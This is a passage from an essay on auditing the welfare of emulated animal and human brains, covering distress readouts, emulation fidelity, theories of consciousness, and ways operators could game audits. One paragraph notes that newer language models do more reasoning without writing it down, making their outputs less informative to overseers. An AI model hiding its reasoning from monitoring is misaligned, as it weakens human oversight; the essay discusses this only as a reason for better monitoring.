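1. Record living mice during unpleasant, neutral and pleasant events, and fit the weights to separate them.
2. Check the readout on mice that played no part in the fitting.
3. Give those mice morphine or ketamine. The score for unpleasant events should fall while reflexes remain.
4. Present the same events to the emulation and calculate the score from the matching neurons.
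5. Simulate the drug in the emulation. If the score does not fall, do not use the readout.

Most current models would fail at the last step because they represent each connection with a single strength and don't include the type of glutamate receptor that ketamine blocks.

The species that researchers can calibrate also differ from those they can emulate. These studies link their readouts to feelings first in people, who can describe what they feel, and then in mice, because their brains and behaviour are similar to ours. The best emulations are of flies and worms, which are much more distant from us. No comparable readout exists for flies, and researchers don't have an emulated mouse on which to try the existing ones.

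### Calibrating on the emulation's own original

An auditor of an emulated person would have to decide whether to take the weights from a large group of people or from the individual whose brain was copied. Tiemann, Bott and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Neural encoding of pain is robust within but unstable between individuals*. They gave 161 healthy people 80 brief painful laser pulses on the hand, asked them to rate each one from 0 to 100, and recorded their brain activity with scalp electrodes. They repeated the session four weeks later and also tested their results on 111 people from another experiment.

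The researchers used the recordings to study why the same pulse hurts some people more than others, and why it hurts the same person more at some times than at others.

| Comparison | Variation in ratings explained | Same people four weeks later | Different group of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between people | 14–17% | Held up | Failed, with about 0% explained |
| Within a person, from pulse to pulse | About 8% | Held up | Held up |
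| Within a person, from one session to the next | 25–27% | Not applicable | Not tested |

A score above a fixed limit would therefore be weak evidence that one emulated person is in more pain than another. A change in the same emulation's score over time is better evidence, because the patterns within individuals held up across groups. An audit could compare each emulation with its own baseline instead of applying one limit to all.

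Even so, the patterns explained only a small part of the variation in pain. Scalp electrodes pick up the blurred activity of millions of cells, and a readout with access to every neuron might do far better. Nobody can yet test this in people. Researchers would also have to record the original brain's activity before mapping its wiring, because mapping currently requires slicing the brain.

### How faithful the emulation has to be

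A readout calibrated on a living brain will work in an emulation only if the same neurons have the same function in both. Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, show that a model can easily lose this match. They studied the circuit that tracks which direction a fly is facing. In a living fly, a patch of activity moves around a ring of neurons as the fly turns, and stays in place when the fly stands still in the dark.

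The researchers built the circuit from maps of four flies and trained the models to remember a direction, which they did with errors of only 0.3° to 1.6°. Changing the strength of all connections by 1% raised the errors to between 10° and 28°. A living fly's compass drifts only gradually in the dark, so the models reproduced the behaviour without the robustness of the real circuit.

Models also failed when the researchers moved their trained settings to the wiring map of another fly. The typical error was 82° to 92°, where guessing would give 90°. Models could do almost as badly on a different map of the same fly. Two programs for detecting the contacts between neurons produced maps of one brain that differed about 80% as much as the maps of the two most similar flies. After the researchers readjusted about 30 settings, models moved between these two maps still had a typical error of 61°,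 compared with 57° for models moved between flies.

These circuits are small, with just over 400 neurons, and remembering an exact direction is an unusually delicate task. A readout that sums thousands of neurons may tolerate more error, but an auditor should not assume that it does, because a routine update to the mapping software could change what the score means without visibly changing behaviour. Yad and Nabila also trained models on thoroughly shuffled wiring. These models could still remember a direction, but the activity that stored it formed a distorted loop instead of a neat ring.

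An auditor could test whether an emulation is faithful enough for a particular readout in several ways.

| Test | A model that would fail it |
|---|---|
| Compare the activity with recordings that the builders did not use | Liu's mushroom body, which hardly ever learned when its active cells matched those of living flies |
| Change all connection strengths by 1% and see whether the score holds | The compass models of Yad and Nabila |
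| Rebuild the emulation from a second map of the same brain | The same compass models, after a change of detection program |
| Check that activity fades as fast as in the living animal | The smell model by Minnick and colleagues, in which cells stayed on after the odour had gone |

The last test matters most for a readout like Kauvar's. If the readout counted persistent activity as distress, an auditor would wrongly conclude that the fly in the smell model never recovered from the odour. The activity actually persists because the model lacks a mechanism to stop it.

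A readout of pain may work in an emulation that cannot hear, because the emulation only needs to be accurate in the neurons being read, in whatever drives them, and in how long their activity lasts. Observing behaviour is a poor substitute for testing these properties, as the worm-driven fly shows.

### Complete access without understanding

Researchers who study artificial neural networks already have the complete access that an auditor of emulations would have. They can read every connection and value inside a language model, save its state and run it again. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to use this access to explain fully how such models work. This proved difficult, and in December 2026 Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team was turning to work that would benefit safety sooner. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away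 from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

Internal access can still be useful after the change. Lindsey writes that better tools for monitoring a model's internal activity are becoming more urgent, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Their output may therefore become less informative. An auditor of emulations would have the same reason to look inside, since a trained interface can hide what the brain model is doing.

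Emulations should be easier to interpret than language models in one respect, because their internal units come with labels. A neuron in an emulated fly has a type, a position and a counterpart in living flies that researchers have studied for decades. But even a complete, well-labelled record is no use until someone knows which patterns matter. Researchers have had the full wiring map of *C. elegans* for about 40 years, and the most anyone has got from it is a simulated worm that crawls realistically.

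An auditor may have to rely on a readout without fully understanding why it works. Doctors used thermometers to detect fever long before they understood its causes. But such a readout could fail in conditions that its calibration did not cover, such as when an emulation runs without a body or restarts after a long pause, and the score would not show that it had failed.

### The cost of provoking distress

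Researchers usually have to cause distress to show that a measure detects it. The pain studies above used painful laser pulses and nerve injuries, and even the milder study used repeated puffs of air to the eye. Kauvar and colleagues gave people 40 puffs per session, delivered eight at a time with breaks to avoid overwhelming them. Unlike the mice, the human participants had agreed to this and could stop at any time.

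Repeated tests could multiply the harm to an emulation. If an auditor ran the same 40 puffs with and without a simulated drug, using 100 sets of random numbers for each, the emulation would receive 8,000 puffs. It would remember none of them if the auditor restored the saved state each time. But if it can suffer, each run would still have been unpleasant, just as a painful operation is bad for a patient who later forgets it.

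Auditors can reduce the risk of harm from calibration. They can use events that would happen anyway, such as a scheduled change of surroundings. Instead of creating a new problem, they can remove an existing one and test whether the score falls. They can use pleasant and neutral events for most of the calibration and stop adding runs once the result is clear. If the emulation is of a person, they can ask for consent. If an indicator responds to mild events in the same way when the brain model is scrambled, they can discard it before testing it with stronger events.

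A measure tested only on mild discomfort may not work for severe distress, which an audit most needs to detect. Its score might level off, so that agony looked no worse than irritation. For animals and people, researchers can partly fill this gap with recordings from patients already in severe pain. There are no such patients among emulations yet, so an auditor would have to assume that the measure still tracks suffering more severe than any it was tested on.

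## Does uncertainty about experience favour resource measures?

One argument for auditing resources alone is that calibrating an outcome measure may cause distress, whereas auditors can read the size of a virtual cage from the code without harming anyone or guessing.

1. An auditor can know an emulation's environment exactly.
2. Nobody can verify what an emulation experiences, or whether it experiences anything.
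3. An audit should rest on what the auditor can verify.
4. An audit of an emulation should therefore rest on resources.

The first premise is true, provided the auditor also checks what reaches the brain. But in an emulation the auditor can know the outcomes exactly too, down to the activity of each simulated neuron. Both kinds of measure require an inference from a reading to the emulation's welfare, and nobody can verify that inference. "The cage measures 500 square centimetres, so the mouse feels cramped" is one such inference, and "these neurons are firing, so the mouse is in pain" is another. The argument seems to favour resources only because it compares the reading of a resource with the interpretation of an outcome.

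The second premise is also true of living animals, yet farm auditors turned to outcome measures. Evidence about experience can be good even if it isn't proof. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) describes Kate Bainbridge, who at 26 developed an inflammation of the brain and was unresponsive for about five months. Her clinicians presumed she was unconscious, and gave her a feeding tube and an opening in her windpipe without explaining either to her. After recovering, she reported that she had been frightened and in pain, especially when staff suctioned her airway.

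An inspector with a checklist would have found that Bainbridge had food and air. She also needed pain relief and an explanation, which a hospital can provide and an inspector can check, but nobody would have listed them because nobody thought she could feel. Choosing which resources to measure therefore already involves a judgement about experience.

For other unresponsive patients, the best evidence came from brain scans. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Birch describes how researchers asked patients to imagine playing tennis to answer yes to a question, and finding their way around a house to answer no. The two tasks look very different on a scan, and some patients gave clear answers.

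A good reason for the third premise is that an operator who fails an audit should be able to see why and dispute the result. But an auditor can verify many facts that have nothing to do with welfare, such as the number of lines in the code. A more sensible premise is that when two measures track welfare about equally well, an auditor should prefer the one that is easier to verify. The argument then depends on virtual resources tracking an emulation's welfare as well as outcomes do, and nobody has evidence that they do.

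Birch illustrates the need for such evidence with someone who warns people never to use antibacterial soap on a Tuesday, because on Tuesdays it causes the bacteria unbearable pain. The advice is unreasonable, even though nobody can prove that bacteria feel nothing, because no evidence favours Wednesday over Tuesday. A rule that every emulated fly must have virtual water would have the same fault if the fly's brain model did not respond to water, because an auditor could enforce the rule perfectly and still have no reason to think that it helped.

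### Whether an emulation feels anything

The second premise combines doubt about whether an emulation feels anything with doubt about what it feels if it does. Whether it feels anything depends on what consciousness is.

Functionalists believe that mental states depend on how the parts of a system work together, whatever the parts are made of. Computational functionalists add that carrying out the right computations is enough to have those states. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) warns against confusing the two views. For example, a functionalist could believe that pain has to act on real hormones, so processing data about hormones would not be enough. If computational functionalism is true, an emulation that carries out the right computations has the experiences that go with them.

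*Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (Seth, 2025) discusses a well-known thought experiment used to support this view. Surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that give the same outputs for the same inputs, so the person's behaviour never changes. It would be strange if the person's experience faded away while they went on talking about it as before, so the silicon brain is presumably conscious too.

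The philosopher Ned Block replies that the thought experiment assumes what it is supposed to prove. If consciousness depends on living tissue, experience changes as the surgeons proceed, and the person might not notice. Other critics doubt that perfect replacements are possible. Seth mentions that some neurons appear to fire to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their own metabolism. Nitric oxide, which carries signals in the brain, passes freely through cell membranes, so a replacement would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. An emulation faces the same problem with simulated nitric oxide.

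The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022) objects to emulation on similar grounds in *Everything and More*, arguing that a wiring map omits much of what determines a mental state. Neuromodulators act on every neuron and every connection in the roundworm *C. elegans*. In people, drugs can bring on sleep or excitement, probably without changing the wiring.

Mandelbaum also argues that whether an emulation could be conscious depends on which theory of consciousness is right. According to the higher-order thought theory, a mental state is conscious when the subject has another thought about it. According to the global workspace theory, it is conscious when many processes, such as reasoning and speech, can use it. An emulation could meet either of these conditions, but not that of the biological theory, which ties consciousness to the particular way living neurons exchange electrical and chemical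 signals.

Supporters of the biological theory cite an experiment in which people briefly see three rows of four letters. Without a cue, they can report only three or four of the 12 letters. But if the researcher points to one row afterwards, they can report three or four of the letters in that row. They seem to have seen all the letters, including those they could not report, which is a problem for any theory that equates experiencing something with being able to report it. Other researchers dispute this interpretation.

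Mandelbaum does not claim that the biological theory is true. He thinks the alternative is that the functions that matter lie below the level of the neuron, perhaps in its chemistry. In that case, an emulation could be conscious, but only if its builders copied far more detail than a wiring map contains. Today's fly models, in which each connection has a single fixed strength, would not be conscious under either theory.

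Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, implies that consciousness depends on a system's hardware rather than its software. On this theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its physical parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. Two machines running the same program can differ greatly in this respect. Tononi and his colleagues conclude that a perfect brain emulation on an ordinary computer would have almost no consciousness, whereas a machine with physical connections like a brain's might have a great deal. The theory is highly controversial.

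In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation, partly because of how each relates to time. An algorithm remains the same whether a microsecond or a million years passes between two steps, but a living brain cannot pause like this because it has to keep itself alive from moment to moment. A computational functionalist would say that an emulation running at a quarter of natural speed has the same experiences as one running at full speed. Seth would take an emulation's ability to run at any speed as a sign that it lacks something living brains have.

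| View | Could an emulation on an ordinary computer be conscious? | What an auditor would check |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-order thought | Yes | Whether the brain model monitors its own states |
| Global workspace | Yes | Whether information reaches many parts of the model |
| Functions below the neuron | Only with enough detail | Which chemical processes the model includes |
| Integrated information | Hardly at all | How the physical chip is connected |
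| Biological views | Probably not | Whether anything in the system is alive |

An auditor cannot settle this dispute by asking experts. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise. Their median estimate of the probability that a computer could in principle have experiences was 90%, and they considered brain simulations the most likely kind to have them. But Caviola and Saad recruited partly through groups that study digital minds, and they warn that the sample probably contains too many people who take the idea seriously. *AI and Consciousness* lists Seth and Block among prominent theorists who think conscious AI is far off, if it is possible at all. Someone could also be 90% sure that some computer could be conscious and still doubt that any particular emulated fly is.

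### Why this doubt favours neither kind of measure

If an emulated mouse feels nothing, it can't benefit from a larger virtual cage or be harmed by pain-like activity. Most of the experts Caviola and Saad surveyed doubted that a computer could have any welfare without experience. Doubt about whether the mouse feels anything therefore reduces the value of both resource-based and outcome-based audits.

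Let *p* be the probability that the emulation feels anything. Suppose that, if it does, a resource audit would improve its life by *b*<sub>R</sub> and an outcome audit by *b*<sub>O</sub>. The expected benefits are *p* × *b*<sub>R</sub> and *p* × *b*<sub>O</sub>. If the outcome audit is better when *p* is 1, it is still better when *p* is 0.01.

The doubt can affect the choice if the audits differ in cost. Let the resource audit cost *c*<sub>R</sub> and the outcome audit *c*<sub>O</sub>, and let *h* be the distress that calibrating the outcome measures would cause an emulation that can feel. With everything in the same units, the outcome audit is the better choice when

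*p* × (*b*<sub>O</sub> − *h* − *b*<sub>R</sub>) > *c*<sub>O</sub> − *c*<sub>R</sub>.

If *b*<sub>O</sub> is 50, *h* is 5, *b*<sub>R</sub> is 25 and the outcome audit costs 2 more, the outcome audit is the better choice whenever *p* is above 0.1. Below that, the resource audit is the better choice because it is cheaper, although the evidence it provides has not improved. The difference in cost may be smaller for emulations than for cows, because software can take the readings once researchers have calibrated a brain-state measure.

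Outcomes have one advantage here because they can help an auditor estimate *p*. An animal's behaviour may offer a clue to whether it feels anything, while the virtual trough it drinks from is the same either way.

In uncertain cases, Birch calls a being a sentience candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of feelings that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is also rich enough to identify risks to its welfare and design precautions. He counts all adult vertebrates and insects as candidates, but insect larvae and roundworms only as priorities for further research.

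In Birch's view, a neuron-by-neuron emulation of an insect, fish or mouse is a candidate if it shows the same pattern of behaviour that made the original animal a candidate. He accepts that feelings might depend on processes too small to affect behaviour, but thinks people should not risk assuming that they do. A perfect emulation of a roundworm would not be a candidate, because the worm itself is not. Today's fly models probably fall short too, since they reproduce only a few of a fly's behaviours.

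Birch is much more suspicious of similar behaviour in other machines. Engineers at Imperial College London built robotic patients that grimace under pressure, so that trainee doctors can learn how hard to press. Because someone programmed the grimace, it is no evidence of pain. A language model can likewise produce signs of feeling by drawing on what people have written about feelings. Birch calls it the gaming problem when a system produces the signs people look for without having what those signs normally indicate. He believes the problem does not arise for neuron-by-neuron emulations of animals, and that people should take their behaviour "at face value".

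Birch's exemption is too generous to emulations with trained or hand-written interfaces. The worm-driven fly's gait came from its trained decoder, so it was no better evidence than the robot's grimace. The exemption makes sense only for behaviour that comes from the copied neurons. An auditor can test whether it does by swapping the brain model.

Even behaviour that comes from the copied neurons may not settle the first doubt. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) surveyed people who work on preserving bodies and brains for possible revival. One respondent pointed out that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about becoming an emulation would, by definition, go on expressing enthusiasm. If integrated information theory is right, such an emulation could describe its happiness in the original's words and feel almost nothing.

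Philosophers disagree about whether a faithful copy of a mind could lack experiences. Computational functionalists hold that a copy running the same computations has the same experiences, so they think it could not. Critics who deny that perfect replacement parts are possible would expect the copy to eventually behave differently from the original. *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, a reply to Mandelbaum, notes that his worry assumes two creatures could behave identically even if only one was conscious.

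An emulated person's reports may still help with the second doubt. If the emulation has experiences at all, and its answers come from the copied brain, then "my head hurts" is about as informative as it would have been from the original person.

### What it feels, if it feels anything

The second doubt affects the two kinds of measure differently because they depend on different assumptions, either of which can be false while the other is true. An auditor who uses resource measures assumes that the emulation has the same needs as the original, such as a mouse's need for a nest, while one who uses outcome measures assumes that it shows the same signs, so that whatever indicates pain in a living mouse also indicates pain in the emulation.

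A faithful emulation of a mouse might be kept in a bare virtual cage, with no nest, shelter or company, and with a working interface that gives the brain the input such a cage would produce. An auditor who compares the code with a good standard for living mice will fail the cage at once. An outcome audit should fail it too, but perhaps only after the mouse has been miserable long enough to show it. The resource measure does better here because it gives an earlier warning.

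The resource audit works here only because the emulation is faithful, and the auditor cannot establish that by inspecting the cage. Someone has to compare the emulation's brain activity and behaviour with those of a living mouse. The audit therefore relies on outcome evidence even in the case that suits it best.

Suppose the mapping software missed many of the inhibitory contacts in an emulated mouse's pain circuit, so the circuit stays active although nothing has injured the mouse. If the cage has everything a mouse could want, a resource-based audit would still give the operator the top score. No measurement of the cage would reveal the problem, and improving the cage would not help.

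An outcome audit might reveal that damage to an emulated mouse has left its pain circuit constantly active. The mouse might guard a paw or stop exploring, and a brain-state measure might show the activity. But the damage could also hide these signs. If it cut the path from the pain circuit to the muscles, the mouse would behave normally. If it also changed the neurons that the brain-state measure uses, the auditor might miss the pain.

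| Emulated mouse | Its life, if it can feel | Resource audit | Outcome audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, bare cage | Bad | Fails it at once | Fails it, perhaps later |
| Constant pain, signs intact, rich cage | Bad | Passes it | Fails it |
| Constant pain, signs also damaged, rich cage | Bad | Passes it | May pass it |
| No circuits for loneliness, alone in an otherwise good cage | Good | Fails it | Passes it |

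The damaged cases matter because the first emulations are likely to have faults, given how much two maps of the same brain can differ. Gizmodo quotes a warning that the first conscious machines could have all kinds of deficits and would be aware of them.

An unreliable outcome measure can be much more useful than an exact resource measure. Suppose 100 emulated mice live in excellent cages, but damage leaves 20 of them in constant pain. A resource audit detects none of the 20, however often the auditor repeats it. An outcome audit that detects 60% of the mice in pain and wrongly flags 10% of the others would flag 12 mice in pain and 8 that are not. The false alarms are a nuisance, but the auditor now has 20 flagged mice to examine more closely, most of which need help.

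### Treating an emulation like its original

Someone who runs an emulation has to decide how to treat it before anyone resolves either doubt. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist who has long studied brain emulation, proposed a "principle of analogy" in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014). As BioEdge quotes it, people should assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly. This is a rule for acting under uncertainty, and it doesn't imply that emulations feel. Sandberg's example, in Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, is a researcher who puts on virtual reality gloves and pinches the tail of a simulated rat. Regulations are strict about doing this to a living rat, and on Sandberg's principle the researcher should be just as reluctant to do it to the simulated one.

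The principle of treating an emulation like the original animal supports both resource and outcome measures. Laboratories already have rules about space, bedding and company for mice, and an operator could apply them to an emulated mouse on its first day, before anyone had calibrated a brain-state measure. But the principle also requires treating the emulation's squeals like a mouse's squeals, which supports using outcome measures as well.

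Sandberg says that emulations deserve the same treatment as the animal "absent countervailing evidence", and finding such evidence depends on measuring outcomes. When Ars Technica asked what it would look like, he gave the example of internal electrical activity that did not resemble the real animal's. He said that activity like an epileptic seizure might also suggest that there was no consciousness, though he found that case more worrying. Both examples are measures of brain state. A resource measure, such as a description of the cage, could not show that the analogy between emulation and animal had failed.

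One objection is that the principle suits faithful emulations, but the damaged mouse may suffer in ways that no ordinary mouse does. Sandberg himself suggests that software might experience something worse than suffering. Treating an emulation as well as its original may therefore not be enough, and an auditor should not conclude that a damaged mouse is all right just because it meets a standard for healthy mice.

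The way the original animal is treated may also be a poor model for how to treat its emulation. According to Ars Technica, even the strictest laboratory standards place few restrictions on what researchers do to invertebrates. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) points out that the US Animal Welfare Act excludes rats and mice, the species researchers use most. An emulated fly or mouse with only the legal protection of its original would have very little. Sandberg's principle makes more sense as a rule about what the original needs than about what the law gives it. Even then, it offers no guidance on pauses or running speed.

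Others object to the caution itself. *A Human-centric Framework for Debating the Ethics of AI Consciousness Under Uncertainty*, a 2025 paper, argues that attributing consciousness to AI has no scientific foundation as long as scientists cannot agree on how to identify it even in living things. This is a fair criticism of anyone who claims to know that an emulation feels, but not of Sandberg, who assumes only that it might. The same lack of agreement makes it just as hard to justify confidently denying that an emulation feels.

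Caution can also do harm. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) argues that with animals, it is usually much worse to overlook feelings than to imagine them, so it makes sense to err on the side of caution, but that with AI, either mistake could do grave harm. Caution about emulated animals could harm living ones. Birch hopes that emulations might replace animals in experiments, but laboratories would have less reason to switch if the rules for both were equally strict.

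Suppose there is a 20% chance that an emulated mouse can feel, and that if it can, a painful experiment hurts it as much as it would hurt a living mouse. Replacing one living mouse with one emulation then reduces the expected suffering by 80%. But emulations are easy to copy, and a laboratory that experimented on more than five of them for each living mouse it spared would increase the expected suffering. Birch fears an "explosion of suffering" if researchers experiment on emulations without limit.

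Birch therefore asks for precautions proportionate to the risk, whereas Sandberg asks for equal treatment. A precaution has to be acceptable in principle, adequate to the risk, no more burdensome than necessary and consistent with how people handle similar risks. Birch would have panels of citizens make these judgements with expert advice. Such a panel can accept a resource rule when the rule imposes little burden and the emulation is probably faithful. But outcome measures are needed to show that the rule is adequate, because they test whether emulations do better under it.

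Emulations' dependence on their creators is a better reason to check resources than uncertainty about experience. Chomanski describes emulations as extremely vulnerable because their creators supply everything they need and are free to withhold it. A hen with too little feed may find some insects in the yard, but an emulated hen cannot find food that nobody has put in the code. If the emulation has the need, a missing resource is therefore strong evidence that the need goes unmet, though the presence of the resource is much weaker evidence that the emulation is well.

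## Meeting the standard by changing the mind or the record

A farmer who fails an outcome audit has to change the barn or the care of the animals. The operator of an emulation could instead edit the emulation until it no longer shows the problem, or alter what the auditor sees. Breeders can already change animals, slowly and within limits, and ethicists have argued since 1999 about whether they should, often using the example of blind hens.

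### Hens that mind crowding less

Hens in large flocks often pull out each other's feathers, and some turn to cannibalism. In *The effect of ’rc’ mutation on the performance of chickens*, Ali (1983) compared sighted hens with hens blinded by a natural mutation, giving each bird either 1,000 or 2,000 square centimetres of space. Over two months, the blind hens laid 12.7% more eggs and kept more of their feathers, and crowding affected their performance less. Ali thought the blind hens were under less stress but called the evidence circumstantial.

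An auditor who scored hens on feather condition would have rated the blind flock higher. *The Blind Hens' Challenge* (Sandøe, Hocking and colleagues, 2014) discusses John Webster's argument that this is a problem for anyone who thinks only welfare matters, because they would have to approve of breeding blind hens for cages and engineering pigs that are barely aware of anything. Webster objects that both would violate the animal's telos, its basic biological and psychological nature.

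Sandøe and colleagues reply that a hen bred to be blind has a different telos from a sighted hen, and that breeding her deprives no existing bird of anything, as blinding a sighted hen would. They also point out that someone who cares only about welfare can oppose blind hens if using them would delay a better way of keeping hens. But if such a change to the animal improves welfare and nothing better is available, they think the burden of argument falls on its opponents.

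They also doubt that blind hens are better off. Collins, Forkman and colleagues (2011), in *Investigating the importance of vision in poultry*, separated chicks from their pen mates for two minutes with either wire mesh or solid wood. Sighted chicks peeped more behind the wood, where they could not see the others, while blind chicks peeped about as often behind either barrier, probably because they were less aware of company. In their home pens, the blind chicks stayed further apart, pecked at the air and walked in circles. At six weeks they weighed 7.4% less than the sighted chicks. In a later experiment that Sandøe and colleagues describe, nearly 30% of the blind chicks died, compared with 4% of the sighted ones.

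The sighted hens in the first experiment had pecked each other badly, so blindness may have been the lesser evil there. Collins and colleagues studied chicks and wanted more research on older birds before drawing a final conclusion.

Feather loss and distress calls indicate particular problems in sighted birds. Blindness reduces these signs and perhaps some of the problems behind them, but it adds hunger and possibly isolation, which neither sign would reveal. Blindness can also make a resource measure misleading. Canadian Poultry's *Insight into Light and Reproduction* describes researchers who had to replace nipple drinkers with cups because blind birds could find the cups more easily. An auditor who counted the nipple drinkers would have credited the barn with water that the hens had trouble finding.

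### Livestock and mice that feel less pain

Other proposals aim at suffering directly. In *Knocking Out Pain in Livestock*, Shriver (2009) relies on the finding that the brain processes a pain's unpleasantness partly separately from its location and intensity. He reports that mice lacking two enzymes, AC1 and AC8, flicked their tails away from heat as usual but licked an injured paw much less over the following hours. Mice lacking another molecule, P311, also reacted normally to heat and pressure but, unlike ordinary mice, did not learn to avoid a place where they had received a painful injection.

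Shriver argues that factory farming causes a great deal of unnecessary suffering and that too few people will become vegetarians to end it. He concludes that farmers ought to replace their animals with ones that do not find pain unpleasant, if they can and if people are willing to eat them, because there would then be less suffering. He accepts that several of these premises could be false. For example, the results in mice might not carry over to pigs and cows.

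A blog post from Oxford's Uehiro Centre lists three objections to changing farm animals so that they suffer less: disability may be bad in itself, factory farming may be wrong whatever the animals feel, and the change could help the industry survive. Another post from the Centre reports a survey in which vegetarians and members of animal protection groups strongly opposed pain-free laboratory animals.

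Reducing the capacity for distress may also remove something worth keeping. Shriver mentions that mammal mothers stop responding to their young's cries after surgeons remove the anterior cingulate cortex, and suggests that a similar change might spare dairy cows the distress of losing their calves. But a cow changed in this way may also fail to care for her calf properly.

Guitchounts's *Are Animal Experiments Justified?* describes the geneticist Kevin Esvelt's plan to let researchers switch pain on and off in laboratory mice. An additive in the food would stop the mice's neurons from making a channel called Nav1.7, without which people do not feel pain from injuries. The mice would grow up feeling pain, so that they learned not to chew their tongues or get into fights, and researchers would switch the pain off just before an experiment.

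*No Pain, No Gain?*, from the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, puts the number of animals used in research in the European Union at about 12 million a year. It summarises a proposal by Matthias Eggel and Katrien Devolder to edit most research animals so that they suffer less. Ethics committees weigh an experiment's harm to animals against its benefits, and Faunalytics' *Pain, Animal Research, And Genetic (Dis)Enhancement* raises the worry that this test could become trivially easy to pass. An anthropologist who spent time in Esvelt's laboratory writes on the CASTAC blog that some ethicists think mice deserve consideration because they can feel pain, so the edit would remove the grounds for protecting them.

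Devora Najjar, Esvelt's student, has a sensible answer to this worry. Pain-free mice would keep all the protections of ordinary mice, and the edit would replace only their painkillers. The philosopher Peter Singer told Guitchounts that he favoured such mice, but warned that they could still be frightened or depressed. Total suffering could even rise if researchers felt free to do worse things to them.

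### Four edits to an emulated mouse

Suppose an emulated mouse lives on a virtual wire floor that hurts its feet. It limps, and a readout of its simulated brain activity gives a high score for distress. The operator could replace the floor with a few lines of code, which would usually be easier than editing the mouse. The operator may be tempted to edit the mouse instead when the painful condition is part of an experiment, when the pain comes from a fault in the brain model that nobody can find, or when better surroundings would need much more computing power.

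The table shows what an auditor would find after each of four edits if the floor stayed the same.

| Edit | Welfare, if the mouse can feel | Check of the floor | Check of behaviour | Brain-state readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the pain signal from the feet | Better | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Block the distress but not the sensation | Probably better | Fails | Probably passes, though reflexes remain | Passes, perhaps wrongly |
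| Block only the limping and squealing | No better, perhaps worse | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Retrain the readout | No better | Fails | Fails | Passes |

Blocking the signal improves welfare because the circuits that produce pain no longer receive their input. But if the virtual body can be injured, the mouse may go on using a damaged foot. Blocking the signal would not help a mouse whose pain starts inside the brain model.

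Blocking the distress should have much the same effect as morphine. But the operator may silence the same neurons that the readout uses, and the score would then fall even if other neurons kept the distress going. Shriver associates the unpleasantness of pain with both the insula and the anterior cingulate, so editing only one of them could leave some of it. The auditor needs a measure that does not depend on the edited neurons, such as whether the mouse learns to avoid places where it gets hurt. The mouse should also still be able to learn where its food is, because a mouse that can't remember places would appear to feel no pain.

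The third edit is the most dangerous because the mouse feels as bad as before, but a keeper who relies on watching it no longer has any warning. If the mouse can no longer shift its weight off a sore foot, it may feel worse. Readings from the brain would still show the problem, unless the operator had tampered with those too.

An auditor could also look for learned dislike.

1. Save the state of the edited mouse and load a copy onto a comfortable floor.
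2. Undo the edit in the copy.
3. Let it choose between its old cage and an unfamiliar one with a comfortable floor.
4. Repeat the test with a mouse that has lived in an identical cage with a comfortable floor.

If the first mouse avoids its old cage and the second does not, the first probably learned to dislike it while the edit was hiding the signs. This comparison works only if the emulation can form memories. It would also miss an edit that stopped the mouse from remembering pain but not from feeling it.

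Retraining the readout changes only the score. The operator might describe it as routine recalibration, so the auditor should keep the original weights and calculate the score independently. A subtler trick is to leave the readout alone and train the emulation to produce low scores. Suppose a readout adds up 10,000 neurons, half with a weight of 0.01 and half with a weight of −0.01. If the first half fires 5.7 times per second on average and the second half 4.3 times, the score is

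0.01 × 5,000 × (5.7 − 4.3) = 70.

If training shifts every neuron by half a pulse per second, to averages of 5.2 and 4.8, the score drops to 20. Each neuron's firing rate changes by only about a tenth, and the mouse may be no less distressed. A second readout that used different neurons and was kept from the operator might expose the trick.

The check of the floor gives the same result in every row of the table. An operator cannot improve the result by editing the mouse, which is an advantage of resource measures. But the check also cannot distinguish a mouse relieved of pain from one prevented from showing it.

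### When a virtual painkiller is justified

Sandberg's proposal for virtual painkillers is an example of the first edit. He told Ars Technica that they could work far better than real ones because the operator would leave out the signals that correspond to pain. Real painkillers affect much more than pain. The rat that Guitchounts prepared for surgery sat in a stupor after an opiate injection. A virtual painkiller could block one pathway and leave the animal alert.

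The case for changing the mind is strongest when changing the surroundings cannot remove the pain. For example, a researcher may need to study how an emulated mouse walks with an injured leg, without needing the injury to hurt. Pain caused by a fault in the brain model is harder to block, because the operator has to block it where it arises and may not know where that is.

Even then, the operator should declare the edit and switch it off when no longer needed, and the auditor should test its effect with a measure that the edit does not directly alter. Najjar's rule also applies, so the mouse would keep every other protection. The score could follow the model of Welfare Quality, in which a farmer who uses an anaesthetic when burning off calves' horn buds gets credit for reducing the pain, but scores lower than one who leaves the horns alone.

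Painkillers can change an experiment's results, although Faunalytics notes that pain and stress already do so in ordinary animals. An operator could measure the effect by running the same experiment without the painkiller, but that run would cause the pain the drug was meant to prevent.

Sandberg also suggested in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that builders could leave out the pain systems. By Sandøe and colleagues' reasoning, this deprives no existing mouse of anything, whereas removing the systems from a running emulation might. The distinction is less clear for emulations than for hens, because an operator can edit a saved mouse before running it, and it is debatable whether this alters the old mouse or creates a new one. The auditor's job is the same either way, because the mouse would show fewer signs of pain than the standard assumes.

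Ars Technica points out that pain is not the only way to suffer. Painkillers don't relieve boredom or loneliness, and io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* reports that Sandberg also wanted virtual animals to have a high quality of life. An operator who gives the mouse painkillers should therefore not get credit for providing space or company.

### A good cage for the auditor

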